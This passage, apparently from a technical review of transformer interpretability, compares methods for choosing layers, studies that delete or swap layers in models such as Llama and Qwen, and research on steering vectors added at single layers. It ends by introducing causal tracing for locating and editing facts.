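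It is also unclear whether high or low entropy is better. Skean and colleagues interpret low entropy in the middle of Pythia as useful filtering, but higher entropy in a mathematics-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 as a sign that the model keeps more context. Two LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3 were more stable under typing errors than the original, but one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower.

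A more basic limit is that these measures ignore the task, so each one always gives the same layer for a given set of texts. In BERT-large, phrases were easiest to find at layer 14, names at layer 17 and links between mentions at layer 21. A single layer used for all three tasks can at best be a good compromise.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. They trained a small neural network on each layer's hidden states to detect whether the model's answer or summary was wrong, then checked how well it did on the layer each measure picked. The scores below show how well the network told wrong outputs from correct ones. They use AUC, the metric from Shachar and colleagues' search for entity types, on which guessing gives 0.5.

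| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama 3.1 8B, answers | Mistral 7B, answers | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | Mistral 7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss (needs labels) | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

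Choosing layers by curvature worked well for Mistral's answers but badly for Llama's summaries, and choosing them by RankMe gave mediocre or poor results throughout. Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the existing measures was reliable and proposed the rule in the fourth row.

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the hidden states without losing much. The estimate uses each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to its nearest. The median of this ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in 20, because with more directions available, more neighbours can be almost equally close. In these models, intrinsic dimension usually peaks in the middle layers and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second the return of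 word-level detail as the model prepares its next token. Their rule selects the layer at the first peak, unless the dimension keeps rising over the next few layers.

They devised this rule after looking at the curves for the question-answering data, so it was partly bound to succeed there. The summaries are a fairer test, and the rule also did best on them. But it saves less than it seems to, because training the detector requires labels anyway. In practice, it saves computing time. Choosing among Llama's 32 layers takes about 10 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for training a small network on each one and comparing their losses.

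Other measures may be more useful for choosing a model than for choosing a layer. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) measured how far the main directions of the hidden states move between a model's first and last layers. Across 25 embedding models, this distance had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with performance on 30 MTEB tasks. The result helps in deciding which of the 25 models to try first, but it doesn't show which layer to use.

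### Filtering noise or preparing the next word

Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers do well because they keep the information that tasks need but have discarded low-level noise. Their main evidence is that prompt entropy dips in the middle of Pythia, around the depth where the model often does best on the tasks. The dip deepens during training and is larger in bigger Pythia models, up to one billion parameters. When they replaced some tokens with random ones, entropy rose mostly in the first few layers, as if later layers had filtered out the noise.

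But the dip in entropy can have a much simpler cause. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced it to the first token of the text, whose hidden-state vector becomes far longer than the others in the middle layers. They proved that this alone forces entropy down. Suppose 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors, the first of length 1,000 and the other 99 of length 10. The first vector accounts for 99 per cent of the total squared length, and the exponential of the entropy is only about 1.1. Without the first token, it would be 99.

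This resembles the collapse that Li and Subramani found in the middle layers of several decoders, which also left most of the information readable. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Layer by Layer*, still regard the compression as a real stage of processing. But low prompt entropy can't show that a layer has removed noise from the other tokens, because the entropy would also change little with random tokens if one huge vector dominated it.

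Direct tests of the lowest-entropy layers have given conflicting results. Rizwan and colleagues scored every layer of the models from their word-identity study on MTEB. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose through the early layers, fell or stalled at around 40 to 60 per cent depth, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. The drop or stall occurred where prompt entropy was lowest and starting to rise again, which is where the balance explanation predicts the best scores.

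In a conference talk about *Layer by Layer*, Skean (2025) advised testing layers between 20 and 70 per cent of the depth and using prompt entropy to find the best ones. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, the layer with the lowest entropy was often one of the weaker layers. The two studies used different models and partly different tasks, and it isn't clear which difference matters more.

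The rival explanation is that the last layers of a decoder lose general information as they specialise in predicting the next token. BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last, even though its entropy stays high throughout, so the effect doesn't require a sharp mid-layer dip in entropy. BERT's entropy probably stays high because the model can see the whole text at once and doesn't have to compress it as much. Specialisation can explain BERT's result if we extend it to predicting masked words, and the sudden fall in BERT-large's NER scores over the last four layers looks more like preparation for output than like noise returning. In Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison, ELECTRA, which doesn't have to produce words, also kept more linguistic information in its last layer than BERT did.

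Results from vision models fit both explanations. Skean and colleagues found that image classification accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four vision transformers. In a fifth, AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, accuracy peaked in the middle, where entropy also dipped. They conclude that predicting the next item, rather than the type of data, causes the pattern. But next-item prediction could cause it through either compression in the middle or specialisation at the end, and the AIM result doesn't show which. Two of the other four models were trained to reconstruct hidden patches, much as BERT recovers masked words. Their last layers were still the best, which the simplest version of the specialisation account would not lead us to expect.

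The two explanations may also apply to different parts of the network. Specialisation explains why the last layer is poor, but not why the best layer is sometimes near the middle rather than just before the end. To test both explanations, researchers could score every layer of the matched encoders and decoders that Weller and colleagues trained on the same data. They could also score decoders without a compression valley. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports no clear valley in models with gated attention, which can scale down what attention adds. If the middle layers of such decoders still beat the last by a wide margin, compression can't be the main cause.

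### Training the last layer to be useful

If specialisation is the cause, training a model to produce embeddings from its last layer should remove most of that layer's disadvantage. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) supports this prediction. It tests models that score a match by combining one vector for the whole input with separate vectors for its tokens. The whole-input vector always came from the last layer, while the token vectors were taken from different layers in turn. For jina-embeddings-v4, the last layer beat every intermediate layer by more than 2.5 points. For the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding, layer 20 of 28 scored highest at 80.16, but the last layer scored 80.10. All the layers tested from layer 4 onwards were within 0.8 points of one another.

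The last layer can also do well when the new task resembles word prediction. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) trains a topic model using a small language model's word predictions. The topic model worked best with the language model's final hidden states, but only slightly better than with those from a layer three quarters of the way up.

Decoders and encoders still differ after training for embeddings, however. Jiang and colleagues measured how sharply the main directions of the hidden states change course from layer to layer. On average, the sharpest change came at 56 per cent of the depth in encoder-based embedding models, 89 per cent in decoder-based ones and 78 per cent in ordinary decoders. The groups of models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers didn't score the intermediate layers on the tasks. Still, a depth that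 works well in an encoder-based embedding model may be a poor starting point in a decoder-based one.

### Different properties and ways of extracting vectors

Tikhomirova and Wulff provide the clearest evidence that the last layer is not the best one in large decoders. The smallest decoder they tested has 14 billion parameters. The last layer did not have the highest selectivity for any of the 58 psycholinguistic properties of words in any model. In the decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network less than 1 per cent of the time.

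The result for encoders depends on which score is used. Selectivity is the probe's R² (the share of variation it predicts) on a property's real values minus its R² on shuffled ones. The R² on shuffled values was negative, as low as −0.58, because the probe fitted chance patterns that failed on new words. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so a layer can gain selectivity just because probes overfit more on it. The best layer was in the last fifth of an encoder's layers 7 per cent of the time by selectivity, but 30 per cent of the time by ordinary R². The choice of score barely changed the result for decoders.

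Models within each group also differed. Qwen3 32B had a sharp peak in the middle, while RoBERTa-large encoded the properties about equally strongly across a broad range of layers. Results also varied by task. In Rizwan and colleagues' tests, clustering generally improved with depth and reranking stayed almost level, so neither showed the mid-depth weakness they found on other tasks.

How researchers extract the vectors can matter as much as which model they use. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tests decoders with prompts, such as one asking for a sentence's meaning in one word, and uses the hidden state from which the model would produce that word. On sentence similarity, some earlier layer always beat the last layer of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, but the second-to-last layer was best or close to it. Such a prompt makes the next word depend on the meaning of the whole sentence, which may be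 why the useful information lasts almost to the final layer.

The choice of token also matters. Wang and colleagues first used the hidden state of the last generated token, but Llama often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself. Using the last token of the first sentence instead improved detection, much more for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence.

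Rescaling a model's hidden states can change the order in which categories appear to become readable across its layers. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens) trained probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognise 16 categories of task, such as logical reasoning, from 215 prompts. The standard procedure rescaled each number in the hidden states to have the same average and spread across prompts. Without that step, the order in which categories became readable had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the original order. When Bouwens instead scaled every hidden state to the same length, the correlation was 0.10. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable in the early, middle or late layers.

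## Deleting whole layers

Researchers can also study a layer by deleting it and measuring how much worse the model becomes. This removes everything the layer would have added to the hidden states, rather than one kind of information, as when researchers erase part of speech from BERT.

### Why a model can run without one of its layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the vector carried forward for each token. To delete layer 10, researchers leave out its addition and pass h(9), the stream after layer 9, straight to layer 11. The stream still contains the embedding and everything the first nine layers added. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work in which image networks kept working after losing a layer only if they were built from such additions. It also reports deletion tests on transformers, in which only the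 first layer was crucial and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

The later layers also add something different, because layer 11 now receives a different input. Deletion should therefore do little harm only if h(9) and h(10) are similar. Deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one, because the change affects more layers.

### Removing up to half of Llama 2

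Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this reasoning to choose which layers to delete. They measured the angle between the last token's hidden states at two depths:

distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. To remove n layers, they deleted the block of n consecutive layers whose input and output were closest. They then usually "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text.

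"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" tested seven decoders with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then fell suddenly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The fall came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models. The layers that changed the hidden state least were usually deep ones, but the last layer changed it a lot and had to stay.

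The deleted layers did contribute to next-word prediction, though. Even after healing, the prediction error rose steadily with each layer removed, including where MMLU accuracy stayed level. In Llama 2 70B, scores also fell straight away on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones help with reasoning. Healing makes this harder to judge because the scores then partly reflect what the remaining layers learned from the extra training.

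### Swapping neighbours and the four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without fine-tuning. The models typically kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic, so the researchers described that layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but not GPT-2's.

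Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so these layers don't depend strictly on their order. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) also found the middle layers surprisingly uniform. For some kinds of problem, models still worked when their layers were reordered or run in parallel.

Lad and colleagues combined their results with other measurements to propose four stages of processing:

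| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion does great damage |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information from context | Probes improve, but the predicted word is still far from the final one |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85 per cent depth |
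| Residual sharpening | Removes information that is no longer needed | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The logit lens tracks the prediction through the network by applying the model's output layer to earlier hidden states. Measured this way, the prediction began to approach its final form about halfway through.

Deleting layers only distinguishes the two ends of the network from the middle. The finer divisions come from the other measurements, which are averaged over many tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once, so the order of the stages is no stricter than the pipeline order in BERT.

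### One benchmark scored in three ways

Most of these tests used likelihood: the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to fixed answers or to the next word. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, checked whether the choice of scoring method affects which layers seem important. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored each damaged model on MMLU in three ways:

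- by the likelihood of the fixed answer options
- by the likelihood of a continuation, token by token
- by the answer the model generated

With both likelihood methods, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to generate an answer, deleting middle and deep layers also substantially reduced performance. A deep layer could therefore look dispensable or necessary on the same questions, depending on the evaluation method.

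A likelihood test is easier to pass than one that requires the model to generate text freely. Suppose a damaged model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10, the three wrong options 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, and all other text 0.80. The likelihood method counts this as correct because it compares only the four options. If the same model generates text freely, it will probably start with something other than these options, and each wrong token then becomes part of the text it continues from.

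Song and colleagues also compared tasks. The drops below are the largest they report from deleting a single layer, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1:

| Task | Scoring | Model | Largest drop | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | Early |
| MathQA | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | Early, with some loss in the middle |
| Looking up a stored value | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | First few |
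| Looking up a stored value | Likelihood | LLaMA 1 7B | 0.6 | First two, with some loss in the middle |
| GSM8K | Generated text | Qwen3 8B | Over 0.5 | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |
| GSM8K | Generated text | Llama 3.1 8B | About 0.6 | Early and middle |

Their second way of computing accuracy gave larger drops of 0.5 on HellaSwag and 0.08 on MathQA.

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deep ones. The table supports the claim about knowledge and retrieval better than the claim about reasoning. MathQA and GSM8K both test maths, but MathQA is multiple choice, so the difference between their results could come from the scoring as easily as from the reasoning. In Llama, the layers that mattered most for GSM8K weren't deep. Layer 35 of Qwen3 8B is its last (the paper numbers layers from 0), and deleting a model's last layer can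 harm performance on any task. Removing single attention heads from that layer lowered accuracy by up to about 0.6, and Song and colleagues call these heads "reasoning heads". To justify the name, they would need to show that the same heads matter much less for writing that involves no reasoning.

The HellaSwag results also show the risk of comparing deletion studies too directly. Llama 2 70B got worse at the benchmark as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed a run of layers, whereas removing any single middle or late layer hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B.

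### Losing an answer or losing the ability

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) scored Qwen2.5 7B in two ways on simple arithmetic problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6". In one test, the model only had to give the correct digit the highest probability, while in the other it had to write out an answer.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct digit most likely (%) | Correct written answer (%) |
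|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96 | 80 |
| Seven of 28 layers deleted | 37 | 22 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 74 | 59 |

Both scores fell by almost 60 points, so here the deletion damaged the model's ability to do arithmetic, not just its ability to write answers. Fine-tuning on text generated by the intact model recovered only part of the loss.

Other kinds of damage mostly change which answer is most likely, and the model can still produce most of the correct answers when sampled several times. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights from Qwen3 8B instead of deleting layers. The share of questions that the model answered correctly with its most likely output fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share for which at least one of ten sampled answers was correct fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent.

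### What large and small damage can hide

A large drop in accuracy doesn't show which ability the model lost. The intact Qwen model got about 11 per cent of GSM8K problems wrong, and the version with seven layers deleted and fine-tuning afterwards got about 71 per cent wrong. Shrestha and colleagues had another language model classify 100 wrong answers from each. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors stayed almost the same, at 67 and 66. As a share of all problems, pure calculation errors therefore rose from 1.5 to 16 per cent and logic errors from roughly 7 to 47 per cent, so most of the additional failures involved logic.

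After Shrestha and colleagues deleted two layers from the end of Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it, the model kept 87 per cent of its GSM8K score but only 4 per cent of its score for summarising news. When they instead deleted the two layers that changed the hidden states least, it kept 93 per cent of its GSM8K score and 98 per cent of its summarising score. A fault in the output may explain the 4 per cent more plausibly than the last layers specialising in summaries. For instance, deleting one layer of Mistral 7B made it keep generating text after it had given a valid answer.

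A small drop in score is just as ambiguous. The layer may have done little, the test may not have depended on what it did (as with MMLU in Gromov and colleagues' experiments), or the rest of the network may have made up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled the attention step in one layer, attention in another layer compensated.

Even the final normalisation can compensate for a deleted component. Suppose the last hidden state is (3, 4), and the first number supports the correct word. Normalising the vector to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the component that supplied the 4 leaves (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0), so support for the correct word grows from 0.6 to 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this kind of effect in Pythia 160M by removing an attention head so late in the network that only the normalisation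 could compensate.

Some apparent repair may not be a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some attention heads already work against others in the intact model. Removing a head then also weakens the opposition to it, which reduces the net loss.

Compensation also means that the effect of deleting several layers isn't the sum of the effects of deleting each one. If either of two layers can do a job, deleting one does no harm, but deleting both does. Shrestha and colleagues therefore use single deletions to find possible weaknesses, not to predict the effect of removing seven layers.

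### Do models use their depth efficiently?

If a model can lose many layers, its depth may be partly wasted. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. The change was large for layers in the first half and much smaller for those in the second half, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's output.

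They then skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and looked at the effect on the tokens after that point. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens. These layers seem to refine the prediction for the current token, without computing results that later tokens use.

This is compatible with the damage that Song and colleagues found in generated answers. Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed, so a worse prediction for one token couldn't change the tokens after it. But when a model writes its own answer, a late layer can change which word the model chooses, and that can affect everything that follows.

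Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the model relied more on deeper layers for harder problems. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in a question, though they used only 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. This supports choosing a layer at the same relative depth when moving between models in one family, but provides little evidence about moving between families, such as from Llama to Mistral.

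Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which Qwen2.5 models stop building new information and start refining their predictions. Its relative depth changed little with model size, task difficulty or training on long chains of reasoning, but depended heavily on the measure. For the instruction-tuned 14B model on HellaSwag, the point came at 58 per cent of the depth using the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the residual stream, and at 85 or 96 per cent using two versions of the logit lens. The researchers acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, so "effective depth" is not yet a reliable count of the layers a model needs.

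Transformers may also use their depth in a fixed way because of how they are trained, rather than because they can't adapt it. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task. The models showed the clearest signs of adapting their depth, reaching plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems, when the training didn't try to preserve their general language ability.

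## Steering a model at one layer

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to the hidden states that one layer produces, then check whether the model's output changes as they intended. This is the most direct test of whether a property can be changed at that layer. Steering can also make a model more cheerful or less inclined to flatter, for example, with little compute and no retraining.

### Making a steering vector

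The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the property and one without it. Researchers run both through the model, record the hidden states at layer l, and subtract one mean from the other:

v(l) = mean of h(l) with the property − mean of h(l) without it

While the model runs, they replace each hidden state at that layer with

h(l) + α × v(l)

where α sets the strength. A negative α steers the other way. The remaining layers then run as usual.

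Suppose two joyful sentences have the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two neutral ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 0). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes a new token's hidden state from (1, 4) to (2.5, 4). Mean projection, one of the methods for erasing part of speech from BERT, removes this kind of direction from hidden states instead of pushing them along it.

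The same α can make a large relative change to the hidden state at one layer and a small one at another, because hidden states usually grow in length with depth. A vector of length 6 is 12 per cent as long as a hidden state of length 50, but only 1.2 per cent as long as one of length 500. A fair comparison of layers therefore has to scale the vector to the length of the hidden states it is added to.

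A test of steering also has to measure what the model produces, but Li and Subramani judged their inflection steering only with a probe. In the studies below, the researchers run the rest of the model and score its answers or the text it writes.

### Reading at layer 27, steering at layer 20

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the layer where a probe reads a property best is also the best layer for steering it. The tests used three models that handle text, sound and images. The data covered five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness), with 25 texts, 25 audio clips and 25 images for each.

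They trained linear probes at every layer to recognise the emotion. They also made a steering vector for each layer from the difference in means, after removing the two directions in which the hidden states varied most. They scaled the vector they added to a fixed share of the hidden state's length, usually 12 per cent. A separate classifier then estimated how strongly the model's replies to neutral prompts expressed the target emotion.

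| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27 is Qwen's last. The final column shows how closely probe accuracy and steering effect rise and fall together.

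In all three models, the layer with the highest probe score is at least seven layers away from the layer that steers best. Before extending the test to the other two models, Wang and colleagues had decided to count a gap if these peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between probe score and steering was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second. A layer's probe score therefore gives some indication of how well it steers, even though the highest-scoring layer is not the best one to steer.

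The distance between peaks also makes the disagreement in Qwen look larger than it is. Probe accuracy had already reached 95 per cent of its maximum by layer 20, the best steering layer, so choosing the first layer where the probe was nearly at its best would have worked well. The peak at layer 27 also comes from a demanding probe, trained on sounds or images and tested on text, and an ordinary text probe might have peaked at a different layer.

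Wang and colleagues also conclude that the best steering depth is stable across architectures, at 0.48 to 0.74, while the best probing depth ranges from 0.29 to 1.00. Three models are too few to establish that steering depth is stable, because three depths picked at random would fall within a range as narrow as the steering range about one time in six.

Much of the contrast also depends on MiniCPM, the model in which steering worked worst. Steering it towards joy at four layers together raised the classifier's average probability of joy by only 0.02, which was indistinguishable from no effect. If steering barely works in a model, the position of its best layer means little. In the other two models, the probing peaks are closer together (0.81 and 1.00) than the steering peaks (0.48 and 0.74). The firmer result is that in both of these models, steering worked best at a layer well before the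 one where the probe worked best.

### How much the choice of layer matters

The paper's headline figure is that steering in the right place is about 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's favourite layer. This compares four layers with one. The figures below are for joy in Qwen, with 30 prompts:

| Where the vector was added | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random vector |
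|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| Layer 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layer 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

Steering at layer 18 alone has about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27 alone. This ratio is uncertain because the effect at layer 27 could be zero and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. A larger test, with 20 prompts and five random seeds at each of the 28 layers, supports the result for layer 18, where steering raised the probability of joy by 0.194.

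The evidence on where to steer Qwen is mostly about joy. The best layer was 17 for anger, 18 for joy and 20 for sadness, but the effects on anger and sadness were much smaller than on joy, at 0.079 and 0.040. When GPT-5.5 replaced the classifier as judge, in a test of the four-layer version on 150 prompts, joy rose by 0.246 and anger and sadness by only about 0.02 each.

### A gap in one diffusion model but not another

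Two diffusion language models offer a cleaner comparison, because they differ in little except their training objective. Diffusion models start from heavily corrupted text, such as a row of mask symbols, and refine all the positions over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied four of them, including the two compared here, MDLM and SEDD. Both have 124 million parameters, 12 layers and the same training text. MDLM learns to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of possible texts.

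The researchers steered with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. They found the features that differed most between positive and negative film reviews and raised or lowered them while the model generated text. They measured the swing, which is the difference between the share of positive texts under the strongest steering in one direction and the share under the strongest steering in the other.

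| Layers steered in MDLM | Swing (percentage points) | Probe accuracy at those layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | 74.2 | 82.7 to 84.0 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 70.3 | 84.0 to 84.7 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 62.1 | 84.0 to 84.7 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 59.8 | 84.0 to 84.4 |

Steering became weaker with depth, although the probe did slightly better in the later layers. In SEDD, by contrast, steering was stronger in the later layers, with a swing of 90.8 points for layers 8 to 10 and 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. The probe was also more accurate in the later layers.

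Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines whether there is a gap. The comparison makes this plausible, but it includes only one model per objective. MDLM's probe scores also vary by only 0.7 points from layer 7 upwards, so they barely distinguish these layers. The best window was the earliest one in the table, so layers 3 to 5 might have done better still.

A third model, LLaDA, complicates the explanation. It has eight billion parameters and, like MDLM, is trained to fill in masks. Its probe accuracy peaked at layer 23 of 32, but steering had the largest effect at layer 26, which alone produced a swing of 67 points. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a mild version of MDLM's gap because the individual features that best separated the two classes were at layer 14. But steering worked best at a late layer in LLaDA, whereas it worked better at the earlier layers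 in MDLM.

### Too few layers left

One explanation for the gap is that too few layers remain to act on a change made late in the network. A vector added at the last layer can only shift the vocabulary scores, by much the same amounts regardless of the text. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can combine it with the context, and attention can carry its effects to other tokens.

Wang and colleagues argue that steering works best just before the model settles on a word, when it already represents the target emotion. They looked for evidence of this in Qwen with the logit lens, which applies the output layer to earlier hidden states. Up to layer 22, the word for the emotion typically ranked in the tens of thousands among candidates for the next token. At layer 23 it jumped to the top. They had predicted that steering would peak within four layers of the jump, and in this analysis they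 put the peak at layer 19, exactly four layers away.

They then combined the two requirements in a formula:

steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

Here θ is the lowest useful probe accuracy, and τ is the largest number of remaining layers that is still too few to help. Suppose θ = 0.5 and τ = 0 in a 28-layer model, and the probe's accuracy is 0.55 at layer 12, 0.70 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 27. The products are 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, 0.20 × 7 = 1.4 and 0.25 × 0 = 0, so layer 20 has the highest product, although the probe is most accurate at layer 27.

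The formula gave the right layer for Qwen and missed by one for Phi-4. This is weak support, because the researchers fitted θ and τ separately to each model to predict a single number. For MiniCPM, even the best fit missed by nine layers. The formula can never put the best steering layer later than the best probing layer, because both factors can only stay level or fall after the probe's peak. In MiniCPM and LLaDA, the best steering layer does come later, so the formula can't give the right layer for either model.

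Steering MDLM works less well at deeper layers, which fits this explanation, and Zhou and colleagues offer the same one. But SEDD has the same number of layers, and steering it works better at late layers, so the number of layers remaining after the steered one can't be the only factor.

### Fading on the way up

A change made at an early layer carries a different risk, because later layers may undo it. When researchers erased part-of-speech information at an earlier layer of BERT, later layers often recovered it, and they could similarly cancel a vector that researchers add.

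Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, seem to have found this in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the hidden state at the end of each sentence, before the model had seen any question about emotion. At layer 9, where the probes were about as accurate as at any other layer, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

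The researchers then used the probe's weights as a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single layer didn't change the model's ratings. Probes detected the added happiness at the steered layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers, before it could reach the output. When the researchers steered every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair by the model. But each later probe reads its own direction, and these directions can differ from layer to layer. If the added vector lies along (1, 0), a probe that reads only (0, 1) won't detect it, even if it is still there in full. To distinguish self-repair from a change in probe direction, researchers could subtract the unsteered hidden state from the steered one at each later layer and measure how much of the original vector remains.

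The fading also depended on how the vector was computed. A difference-in-means vector worked at a single layer of the same model. Llama therefore doesn't cancel every change made at an early layer, and a layer chosen for its probe accuracy can be a good place to steer.

### Directions that a probe reads and the model may not use

This contrast between vectors suggests a third explanation, that a probe can read a property from a direction the model doesn't use. Training sets a probe's weights to predict the property, and the direction that predicts it best isn't always the one along which the property varies.

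Suppose the first number in a hidden state is a story's happiness plus its length, and the second is its length alone. The best probe for happiness subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If happy and sad stories are equally long on average, the difference between their mean hidden states lies along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also lower the number for length, which is unrelated to happiness, and the effect on later layers is hard to predict.

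Zhou and colleagues compared difference-in-means vectors with probe weights in their diffusion models and mostly found the same ranking. In SEDD, averaged over sentiment, topic and style, difference-in-means vectors gave texts that classifiers assigned to the target class with 97 per cent confidence, at a perplexity of 73. Probe weights gave 93 per cent at a perplexity of 136, so the texts were much less natural. Difference-in-means vectors also had the stronger effect in LLaDA and in the fourth model, DREAM. In MDLM, probe weights had the stronger effect but damaged the text more.

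None of this proves that the model doesn't use the probe's direction. Lasri and colleagues' erasure tests on grammatical number in BERT are better evidence that a model can use a different encoding from the one a probe finds. Such a mismatch also can't directly explain the gap in Qwen, because Wang and colleagues steered with differences in means at every layer, not with the probe's weights.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

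Researchers had found a similar gap earlier, when they edited facts by changing a model's weights. They used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and scrambled the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original internal states at a single layer, trying each layer in turn. If restoring a layer's states brought back "Paris", that layer seemed to store the fact and so seemed to be the right place to edit it.

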